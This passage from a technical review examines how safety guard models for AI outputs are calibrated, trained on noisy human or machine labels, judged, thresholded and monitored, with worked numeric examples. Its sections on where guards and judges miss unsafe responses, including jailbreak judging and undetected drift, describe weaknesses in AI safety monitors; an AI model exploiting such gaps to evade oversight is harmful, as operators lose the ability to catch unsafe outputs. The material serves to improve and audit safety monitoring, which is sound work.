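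This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two guards have different base models and training objectives, and one score comes from a head while the other comes from a label token. Na gives no ECE for the reasoning guard and no recall for ResponseGuard at the same budget. Rounding may also have caused some of the ties at one. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a number format with no value between 0.996 and 1. If the software also stored the probabilities in that format, comparing logits at higher precision might separate some of the tied texts.

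Averaging over several arguments should in principle restore intermediate scores, but when Na repeatedly sampled the reasoning guard's arguments, two arguments for the same text led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. On average, between 97.5% and 98.7% of a text's arguments would therefore lead to its majority verdict. ResponseGuard was wrong on 15.3% of texts, and the reasoning guard's F1 score on text responses was similar to ResponseGuard's. A score based on agreement among the reasoning guard's arguments would thus probably be overconfident by more than ten percentage points.

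*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) concludes that the guard's verdict is largely fixed before it writes its argument. Stable verdicts alone don't establish this, because every argument could move the score from 9% to 99%. Stronger evidence comes from training the same base model on 127,465 labelled conversations, with and without reasoning. A Llama model with about 1 billion parameters had an average F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. An encoder with 395 million parameters, trained only on labels, reached 82.90.

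### Results in favour of reasoning

Na developed the label-only guards in both papers, so results from other researchers deserve particular weight. Chegini and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning generally improved accuracy, even where it reduced recall at low false-alarm rates. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms may therefore do better with reasoning.

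Reasoning can also help at a strict threshold. On CovidQA, which tests whether answers agree with medical sources, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without it. With reasoning, the model raised few false alarms on this test even at the ordinary threshold. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall at the 1% rate to 79.2%. On the other tests of this kind, the average was about as good as the better mode or better, but it requires running the model in both modes.

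In Na's own tests on prompts, GuardReasoner-VL had an average F1 of 78.7 and ResponseGuard had 75.9. Most of this gap came from two sets of images, and on text prompts it was about one point.

There is less evidence on calibration itself. Chegini and colleagues measured how well the scores separate safe from unsafe texts under a strict limit, which tests ranking rather than calibration. They cite one study in which reasoning improved average calibration and another in which reasoning models often stayed overconfident, sometimes more so after longer reasoning. A guard such as SingGuard, which offers fast and slow modes, probably needs a separate calibration and threshold for each mode.

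### How wrong labels reach the token probability

Developers usually fine-tune a guard that answers directly by raising the probability of the recorded label's token. The loss is −ln P(recorded label), which is ordinary log loss with every token in the vocabulary as a class. The effects of label noise described below are inferences from this loss, and researchers have not yet tested them on guards.

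With the error rates used earlier (2% of safe texts labelled unsafe and 10% of unsafe texts labelled safe), a perfectly fitted guard gives a certainly unsafe text a score of 0.90, while one that has memorised its labels gives its training texts scores near 0 or 1. Fine-tuning also removes a possible warning sign, a large discarded share, because every training answer is "safe" or "unsafe" and the loss pushes the probability of all other tokens towards zero. A small discarded share therefore shows that the guard has learned the answer format, not that the text is clear.

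Systematic labelling errors do more damage than random ones. Lek and colleagues argue that training on a single verdict token encourages shortcuts, because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss. If annotators wrongly marked most harmless questions about credit cards as unsafe, the guard could learn to label a question unsafe just because it mentions credit cards. It would then be confidently wrong about the harmless ones, and testing it on data labelled by the same people would not reveal the error.

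Na also corrupted training labels and reports that the label-only encoder kept a high F1 score even when many labels were wrong. However, F1 does not measure whether the encoder's probabilities were still accurate.

In a reasoning guard, label noise probably affects which argument the guard writes before its verdict. Each training example contains an argument as well as a label. If the argument always supports the recorded label, right or wrong, then it always predicts the verdict that follows, and the loss on the verdict token is lowest at complete certainty, however many labels are wrong. The noise therefore no longer holds the final score below 0.90. Correcting that score for the annotators' error rates would not help either. With the rates above, a score of 0.99 becomes (0.99 − 0.02)/0.88 = 1.10, which the analyst has to clip to 1, even if the guard learned its argument from a mislabelled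 example.

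## Labels and verdicts supplied by language models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers of guard models now get many labels from other language models. A model that writes training labels is called a teacher, and the classifier trained on them is its student. A judge is a language model whose verdicts replace human ones in a test. If the same model is both teacher and judge, the test cannot reveal the mistakes the student learned from that model.

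### Three guards trained on machine labels

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model that learns its safe and unsafe verdicts from WildGuard's training data. GPT-4.1 added labels to the unsafe examples for the kind of harm and the jailbreak strategy. The harm labels affect the verdict because the guard flags any text in which it finds a category of harm, even if its main classifier labels the text safe. Confusing fraud with malware therefore doesn't change the verdict, but finding fraud in a harmless text causes a false alarm. The rule also means that the verdict has no single probability. For example, the guard flags a text if the main classifier gives it an unsafe score of 0.20 but the category "fraud" scores 0.55.

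Zaratiana and colleagues call GPT-4.1's labels "weakly supervised" and mention no human check when they describe the training data. Their main tests use labels from other sources, so GPT-4.1's mistakes should lower the guard's scores there rather than go undetected.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Three classifiers, one of them GPT-4o, judge each response, and the training label is the share that flag it (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). Although these labels resemble a distribution of human annotators' votes, a label of 2/3 doesn't mean that two-thirds of people would object. The description of the labelling doesn't mention any human check.

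The same votes date an attack's success to the first turn at which most of the classifiers flag the response. On average, SafeDream raised its alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that point. If the classifiers usually recognised a successful attack one turn late, nearly all of this lead would disappear.

Hu used two language models only to estimate how many labels were doubtful. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used one to replace labels. They collected public datasets for a guard that handles text, images and audio, and found that many of the original labels were based on keywords without regard to context. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote its reasoning and a proposed label for each item.

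| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Proposed change from safe to unsafe | 341 | 1,353 |
| Proposed change from unsafe to safe | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| Share of labels disputed | 20.9% | 20.3% |

Avinash and colleagues kept every original "unsafe" label on images, so at most 8% of the image labels changed. On text, 97% of the changed labels went from unsafe to safe. The keyword labels may have flagged too much, or Gemini may have applied a more lenient standard, and the counts fit both explanations.

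For the human check, Avinash and colleagues repeatedly audited samples of the proposed changes. They describe these audits as qualitative and report no agreement rate, which a blind human review of a random sample would have supplied. The item counts equal the training and test sets combined, so Gemini reviewed the test items too. Protect's test results therefore partly measure agreement with Gemini, which favours Protect over competitors that did not learn from Gemini's labels.

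### Errors that repeat on similar texts

A language model's mistakes are more common in texts with certain features. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared machine labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

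Haiku's false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 43% even among comments that no rater objected to, so any real rudeness that raters missed explains little of the effect.

When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments, only 2.4% of its verdicts changed, so a vote over repeated runs would preserve nearly all of its errors. A vote among different models would also preserve many of them. Yue and Vance compared seven language models at settings where each flagged about as many comments as the raters did. All seven flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

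Random label errors made Khan and Misri's classifier underconfident. A teacher model's errors, however, are largely predictable from the text, so a student can learn them, and they need not lower its confidence at all.

Suppose a student model scores 1,000 harmless comments that each contain "you" four times, and its teacher has labelled 510 of them toxic. A student that has learned only the general pattern gives every comment a score of 0.51. Its ECE is zero when measured against the teacher's labels but 0.51 when measured against correct labels. A student that learns exactly which comments the teacher flags scores those near 1 and the others near 0. It appears both accurate and calibrated on the teacher's labels, even though it gives 510 harmless comments scores near 1.

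Yue and Vance did not train student models, so this is an inference from how stable and predictable the errors were. The bias may also matter little for guard models, because a "you" did not raise Haiku's false-alarm rate in conversations between people and chatbots. Other features of such conversations could still bias a teacher model's labels in the same way.

### How machine labels change a study's conclusions

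Yue and Vance also asked whether comments become more toxic deeper in a reply thread. The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the raters' labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Deeper replies more often address someone directly. Among non-toxic comments, 61% of those at least six replies down contain "you" or a related word, compared with 23% of those that open a thread. Replacing these words with third-person ones removed two-thirds of the distortion.

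Other repairs reduced the distortion less or increased it. When Yue and Vance used toxicity ratings from Haiku to flag only as many comments as the raters had, about a third of the distortion remained. The distortion increased when they told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, and when they showed it the comment being answered. It also increased when they chose the prompt whose labels agreed best with the raters'. Overall agreement is calculated across all comments, so it doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one part of a thread.

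Calibration has the same weakness. A score can be right on average over all comments and still be too high for deep replies and too low for opening comments. Yue and Vance simulated studies that recalibrated a labeller's scores on a random human-labelled sample and then computed a trend from the recalibrated probabilities, across many labellers, datasets and trends. With 250 human labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the human-labelled result only 21% of the time. With 8,000 labels, this fell to 5%, because more labels narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

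Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, uses the machine scores to choose which comments people should label. It favours comments that strongly affect the trend and whose labels are hard to predict. A model predicts the remaining labels. Threadsafe then uses the human labels to correct the model's average error, weighting each by the inverse of its comment's chance of selection, so the estimate of the trend is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the machine labels are.

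In simulations on the news comments, the typical margin of error was 1.34 points per level with 250 human labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. About 1,000 labels are enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the raters' slight decline from no trend. Each human label in these simulations was the recorded majority vote. When each label came from one randomly chosen rater instead, the margins of error were about 1.5 times as wide.

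### How reliable safety judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures judges on the harder task of deciding whether an attack on a model has produced a harmful response. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, five attack methods and four open models, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. They tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and an Aegis guard, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Three judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%.

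The judges' accuracy depended on the attack, the model and the request. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. JailJudge had an area under the ROC curve between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack, which is too low for any threshold to make its scores reliable. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate raised average accuracy to 70%, but some of the gain may be chance because the requests were selected this way.

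Agreement between judges was weak evidence that they were right. On some requests, they were nearly unanimous and still contradicted the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong, the accuracy of each of the three judges above fell to between 17% and 30%. If judges erred independently, their accuracy would have stayed near its overall level. Some of this drop may come from wrong human labels, since a mistaken label makes every correct judge look wrong. SafeDream's labels come from a majority of three votes, one of them cast by the HarmBench classifier. Even if some human labels are wrong, a vote like this probably removes fewer errors than it would if the judges erred independently.

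These accuracies do not apply to ordinary traffic, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out plain refusals and other easy cases. The accuracies also depend on the definition of harm. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work, so a judge with a stricter definition would lose accuracy for that reason alone.

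By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged responses harmful, so most of the first judge's flags on these attacks were false alarms. The paper gives 78% for the harmful responses and 22% for the harmless ones, apparently by mistake.

### Correcting the share of unsafe texts

Even if many of a judge's verdicts are wrong, it can give a good estimate of how many texts are unsafe, provided its error rates are known. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe texts that it passes. If π is the true share of unsafe texts and p the share that the judge flags, then

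$$\pi=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula corrects a share of verdicts using the same inversion that recovers a true probability from a score under class-conditional noise.

Suppose a judge flags 8% of texts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75, so 4% of the texts are unsafe. To check this, take 1,000 texts of which 40 are unsafe. The judge flags 32 of the unsafe texts and 48 of the 960 safe ones, for a total of 80, or 8%.

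The correction matters most when the flagged share is small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At these rates, the correction lowers a raw share of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw share of 20% at 20%, where misses and false matches cancel.

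It is hard to correct a measured defect rate for a judge's errors when the judge misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions and estimates its sensitivity at about 0.2. At that sensitivity, if the judge flags 10% of cases and raises no false alarms, about half of all cases have a defect. The paper treats such figures as rough illustrations because it measured sensitivity on patterns of defects, not on single turns. The judge flagged nothing in the main batch, so the correction could not recover the true share of defective cases.

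### When the error rates shift

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new texts as on the texts used to measure those rates. If the true specificity in the example is 0.93 instead of 0.95, the share of unsafe texts is 1.4%, not 4%.

Comparisons between models are especially easy to distort. Suppose models A and B both produce 4% unsafe responses, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 on A's responses but 0.92 on B's, perhaps because B's writing style triggers more false flags. The judge flags 8.0% of A's responses and 10.9% of B's. If an analyst corrects both figures with the rates measured on A, the estimates are 4.0% and 7.8%. The correction widens the false difference from 2.9 to 3.8 points, because the formula divides it by 0.75.

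The divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On a balanced test, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so a judge with 55% accuracy has a J of 0.10. Dividing by 0.10 makes the correction multiply any mismatch in error rates by ten.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. In mathematics, each judge's J was fairly similar for both models. In biology, one judge's J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, while the other judge's was 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler corrected both models' results using shared error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

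The news comments show the same failure within a single dataset. Haiku flagged about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of non-toxic ones. The standard correction divides its trend by the difference, 0.46, which is right if the error rates are the same at every depth. But false alarms become more common in deeper replies, so the correction raised the false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

### Combining a small human sample with many machine labels

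A safer method has people label a random sample of the texts in question and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, starts from the share of unsafe texts in the human-labelled sample. It then adjusts for how unusual the sample looks to the judge:

$$\hat\pi=\text{human share in sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's share overall}-\text{judge's share in sample}).$$

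The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and is zero if they are unrelated. Suppose people find 27 unsafe texts in a random sample of 600, or 4.5%. The judge flags 9% of the sample but 8% of all texts, so the sample probably contains slightly too many unsafe texts. For the judge in the earlier example, the best λ is about 0.39, and the estimate becomes 4.5 − 0.39 × (9 − 8) ≈ 4.1%.

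*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a related estimator that uses the human sample to estimate what share of the texts with each verdict are unsafe. With the judge above, 40% of flagged texts and 0.9% of passed texts are unsafe. Since the judge flags 8% of all texts, the overall unsafe share is 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 0.9%, or about 4%.

The table compares the methods when 4% of texts are unsafe, people label 600 random texts and the number of machine labels is practically unlimited. The error-rate correction uses the 600 texts only to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

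| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.6 |
| Error-rate correction | 2.4 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.3 |

The error-rate correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because it doesn't use the number of the 600 texts that people found unsafe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes and the true share of unsafe texts is 4%, it must be about 97% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition for that task, though a judge on an easier benchmark did. PPI++ is the best of the three methods here, but its gain is modest, equivalent to about 250 extra human labels.

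PPI++ works whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the human-labelled sample comes from the same texts as the machine labels. In Fiedler's simulations, it remained reliable when the judge's error rates differed between models, because each model had its own human labels. PPI++ can fail if the share of unsafe texts changes after people have labelled the sample. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction still works after such a change if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If those change too, the operator needs a new human-labelled sample.

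## Scores in use: thresholds, false alarms and human review

Some methods of choosing a threshold work with any score that ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. Others treat the score as a probability, so they give the wrong threshold if the score is miscalibrated.

### Which decisions need calibrated scores

Good ranking is enough when the operator chooses a threshold for one classifier using labelled texts that resemble its traffic. If every score were squared, for example, a threshold of 0.9 would become 0.81 and the classifier would still flag the same texts.

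Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, defend this position from industrial experience. They built a model to detect risky user accounts for the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. This task differs from screening AI outputs but has similar constraints. Their main measure is the share of risky accounts the model catches at a threshold where at least 95% of its flags are right. Extra training on texts about the platform's policies raised this share from 56.2% to 71.3% but worsened ECE from 0.128 to 0.176. Platt scaling then cut ECE to 0.029 and left the share of accounts caught unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the raw score. They fit a threshold to each model's own scores and never reuse it for another model.

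Under that rule, every new model needs its own labelled data before anyone can use it. With calibrated scores, an operator could replace one guard with another and keep the same threshold, because a text that scored 0.9 under either guard would be 90% likely to be unsafe. The two guards might still flag different numbers of texts.

Decisions that depend on how bad each error is also need probabilities. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the policy that minimizes expected harm blocks every text whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 0.5 for a service that considers both errors equally bad and 0.02 for a children's service that considers a miss 49 times as bad. Both services can use the same calibrated scores without new labels.

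An operator needs only a ranking to fill a review queue with the 500 highest-scoring texts. Predicting how many of the 500 will turn out to be unsafe requires calibrated probabilities, as does dividing reviewers between the queues of two classifiers. A text that one classifier scores at 0.6 may need review more urgently than a text that an overconfident classifier scores at 0.8.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods for intervening while a model is still generating text. It finds that a single threshold fitted to a verifier's score is simple and effective, but cautions that the quality of the score limits how well such a monitor can work.

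### When unsafe texts become rarer

Benchmarks often contain about as many unsafe texts as safe ones, and live traffic rarely does. Let π be the share of unsafe texts in the calibration data and π′ their share in live traffic. If nothing else changes, a calibrated score s becomes s′, where

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If a classifier is calibrated on a benchmark where half the outputs are unsafe, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a text is unsafe are 9 to 1. If one output in a thousand is unsafe in live use, the overall odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, and the odds for that text fall to 9 to 999. A text that scores 0.9 then has only about a 0.9% chance of being unsafe. To be 90% likely to be unsafe in live use, a text would need a score of about 0.9999.

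The formula assumes that both safe and unsafe texts in live traffic resemble those in the benchmark. But benchmark builders often choose safe texts that look dangerous, while most live texts are plainly harmless. A live text that scores 0.9 may therefore be more likely to be unsafe than the formula implies, and measuring the difference requires labelled live traffic.

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5. The operator has to subtract a constant from the logit, here ln 999 (about 6.9). Platt scaling can do this, and the subtraction doesn't change the ranking of the texts.

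A threshold chosen for its precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on how common unsafe texts are. In the main test by Wu and colleagues, 596 of 1,000 accounts were risky. Catching 71.3% of them at 95% precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 5.5%. If only 5% of accounts were risky and the catch rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 40% of flags would be right.

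Wu and colleagues applied their threshold to a second set of 4,638 accounts, where 95.7% of flags were correct. This is weak evidence that the threshold would work elsewhere, because the set has about 200 accounts of each type and nearly all the types are risky. Flagging accounts at random would have been correct about nine times in ten.

### False alarms in a million outputs

Suppose a guard screens a million outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe. With 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it flags 900 unsafe outputs and 9,990 safe ones, so only 8.3% of its flags are correct. To make half of them correct at the same recall, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09%.

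Such low rates are realistic for a single kind of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. In a random sample of OpenAI's production traffic at the time, annotators gave 3.4% of texts at least one undesired label, but labeled only 0.03% as hateful threats. The table shows what the same guard would do with a million texts at different rates.

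| Share of texts that are unsafe | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 3.4% (any undesired label) | 30,600 | 9,660 | 76% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.03% (hateful threats) | 270 | 9,997 | 3% |

A false-alarm rate measured on one source of traffic may not hold on another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for several monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, then reset them on a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat. Both times, the monitors caught requests a model refused more often than those it answered, which was the main finding. But an operator's workload depends on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 2% instead of 1%, the guard in the example would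 raise 19,980 false flags instead of 9,990.

Human review removes most false flags, but reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of the flagged outputs they read, they confirm 855 of the 900 unsafe outputs and about 500 of the 9,990 safe ones. More than a third of the confirmed flags are then wrong. A developer who retrains the guard on these verdicts adds those errors to the training data.

### How wrong labels move a threshold

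Operators often choose the threshold that flags 1% of the texts labelled safe. Wrong labels can badly distort this threshold. The annotators from the earlier examples mark 2% of safe texts unsafe and 10% of unsafe texts safe. On a benchmark with 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe texts, they label 10,800 texts safe, and 1,000 of these are unsafe. The 1% limit allows 108 flags among the 10,800.

A good guard gives most of the 1,000 mislabelled texts high scores, and those it flags count towards the false-alarm limit, so the threshold has to rise until the guard flags at most 108 of them. If annotators mislabelled unsafe texts at random, the guard then catches at most about 11% of all unsafe texts, even if it could catch 90% at a true false-alarm rate of 1%. Published recall figures at a 1% false-alarm rate, including the low ones for reasoning guards, may be too low for this reason.

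Setting the threshold on a random sample of live traffic mostly avoids the problem. If one text in a thousand is unsafe, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten unsafe texts. Even if annotators mislabeled all ten as safe, these texts would take up at most ten of the 100 flags allowed.

A precision target is just as sensitive to label noise. If annotators randomly mislabel 10% of unsafe texts as safe, even a guard that flags only unsafe texts has a measured precision of about 90%, and no threshold reliably reaches 95%. If they instead mislabel 4% of unsafe texts and 2% of safe ones, the measured precision reaches 95% only when the true precision is about 99%. The operator therefore sets a stricter threshold than intended and catches fewer unsafe texts.

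Wu and colleagues warn that a few accounts near the threshold can change their main result. Their model caught about 425 risky accounts with about 22 false flags, a precision just above 95%. Changing one of the 425 labels to "benign" would lower precision below 95%, and the threshold would have to rise. When they shortened the prompt by 13% by cutting redundant wording from the policy, the share of risky accounts caught at 95% precision fell from 71.3% to 66.9%, while the share caught at 90% precision barely changed.

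The labels come from the platform's own past decisions, and people recheck a random sample. An account the platform penalised by mistake is labelled risky unless someone rechecked it. If the model repeats the platform's mistakes, its false flags count as correct, and the threshold ends up too low. The same happens to a guard that has learned from its annotators to flag harmless questions about drug doses.

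### Deferring uncertain cases

Many systems act automatically on confident verdicts and send the rest to a person or a slower model. *UniGuard* tests whether a confidence threshold still works on new kinds of input. The researchers trained the guard with and without a loss term that penalises miscalibration, mainly overconfidence. They measured coverage, the share of items that the guard decides itself, and calculated F1 on those items only. For each version, they chose the threshold with the best F1 that kept coverage at 80% or more on the development examples. They then applied it to three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies.

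| Benchmark | Coverage, with calibration loss | Coverage, without | F1, with | F1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73% | 34% | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78% | 42% | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| DynaBench | 76% | 41% | 82.3 | 85.4 |

Coverage stayed close to the intended 80% with the calibration loss, but the guard deferred well over half of the items without it, which could overwhelm a review team. That version was overconfident and probably needed a threshold very close to 1, so a small drop in confidence on unfamiliar inputs would move many items below the threshold.

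The version without the calibration loss had a higher F1 on the items it decided, but it decided only about half as many, presumably the easier ones. A fair comparison would hold coverage equal, or average over all levels of coverage as Hu did for *Safety-Flag*. An operator can restore coverage without labels by setting the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence in a sample of the new traffic. The test therefore shows that the calibration loss made the threshold easier to reuse on new traffic, but not that it made confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

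In *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026), a guard for videos, a small classifier reads the internal state of a vision-language model and decides a case alone if its confidence is at least 0.9. A slower model handles the rest. On the validation videos, the classifier decided 67.4% of cases with 94.9% accuracy, and its overall ECE was 0.054. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same videos to filter the training data and to choose the threshold.

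On separate, AI-generated test videos, the combined system matched the slow model's accuracy of 76.7%, averaged over the classes, and took 1.8 seconds per video instead of 5.0. The fast classifier alone reached 73.1%. Deferral improves decisions only if whoever receives the uncertain cases judges them better than the classifier does. On the validation videos, deferring more cases by raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 quadrupled the running time, while accuracy stayed between 82.0% and 82.9%.

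A single human reviewer may not settle a contested text. If 60% of careful reviewers would block it, the outcome depends on who is on duty. Wu and colleagues put borderline accounts in a separate "gray" class and never act on them automatically. At 95% precision, no model they tested identified more than about a fifth of these accounts. Their system escalates accounts it confidently classifies as risky, releases those it confidently classifies as benign, and leaves the rest to the platform's existing process. The accounts it released amounted to 20% of the earlier system's false alarms, though the company publishes no absolute numbers.

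### Misses that nobody reviews

If reviewers read only flagged outputs, they can measure the guard's precision but not its recall. In the example with a million outputs, they find 900 unsafe ones but can't tell whether the guard caught 90% of 1,000 unsafe outputs or 10% of 9,000.

Retraining on such data makes the problem worse if the developer treats every passed text as safe. Each miss then becomes a wrong label, and the misses tend to share features, such as unfamiliar slang, that the guard already fails to recognise. The retrained guard gives these texts even lower scores, so they are less likely to reach a reviewer.

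The remedy is to read some passed texts too, but a simple random sample is inefficient. The guard in the example passes 989,110 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, so reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. They can find more by sampling heavily just below the threshold and weighting each text by the inverse of its chance of selection. If 80 of the 100 misses are among the 20,000 passed texts with the highest scores, a random 2,000 of these would include about eight, and each would count as ten in the estimate of total misses. The number of unsafe texts with lower scores remains uncertain. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of the other 969,110 and find none unsafe, up to about 1,450 could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence.

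### How OpenAI chose texts to label

Markov and colleagues describe a labelling process that deals with several of these problems. They combined three streams of production texts: a random sample, texts that the current model scored above a threshold, and texts with scores closest to 0.5. About 40% of these texts had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% in a purely random sample. For self-harm, the share rose from 0.09% to 1.85%, so a batch of 2,000 texts would contain about 37 examples instead of two. After three rounds of labelling and retraining, the model had improved more in every category than one trained on random samples. Only the random stream can reveal undesired texts that the model scored low.

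Using scores to select texts for labelling does not in itself distort the probabilities a classifier learns. If 30% of texts with a certain wording are unsafe, the share is still 30% when ten times as many of them are labelled. Selecting texts by label, as in building a balanced benchmark, changes that share. Even with selection by score, estimating precision and ECE for live traffic requires weighting the selected texts back to their natural proportions.

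OpenAI's own traffic was also hard to replace with other data. For self-harm, a model trained on public data had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.06. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.62. In a separate test, the researchers generated large numbers of synthetic texts and labelled them by what the prompt had asked for, without checking that the texts matched. Adding these texts to the training data made the model worse, and the researchers suspect label noise was the cause.

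Auditors first checked annotators by comparing labels on random texts. This is a poor test for rare harms, since an annotator who never marks self-harm agrees with the auditor on 99.9% of texts. The auditors therefore switched to checking, for each category, ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had scored above 0.5. They computed F1 on these texts, treating their own labels as correct. Samples this small give only a rough estimate, and the check cannot find harmful texts that both the annotators and the model missed.

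The team also periodically searched for wrong labels by cross-validation, splitting the training data in half. They flagged every text where the prediction and label disagreed, then audited a random portion of these. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts. This method, like others of its kind, misses errors that annotators make consistently.

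### Monitoring between audits

Audits take time, and traffic can change before the next one. Many operators watch the share of texts that their guard blocks, but Sandoval and Topcu point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) that missed harm leaves this share unchanged. They use the guard's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong under the operator's policy, with one estimator for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. As long as the estimates are calibrated to current traffic, their average gives the guard's error rate without new labels. On held-out data, the estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.011 and 0.014.

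In a simulation, Sandoval and Topcu added texts about a kind of harm that the estimators had not seen in training, and slowly raised the share of these texts in the traffic from zero towards 30%. They did this ten times for each of ten kinds of harm. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the added texts made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic, and about 420 of them had arrived. A new kind of harm that stayed at one text in a thousand would probably go unnoticed.

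The same estimates can also be used to reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. Across three guards and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe texts that the guards had missed. The share of safe texts blocked fell by up to 5.3 percentage points in some tests and rose by up to 7.0 in others. In a million mostly safe outputs, a seven-point rise would block about 70,000 more safe ones. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the labels for the estimators, so any consistent mistakes it makes would affect both the corrections and the alarms.
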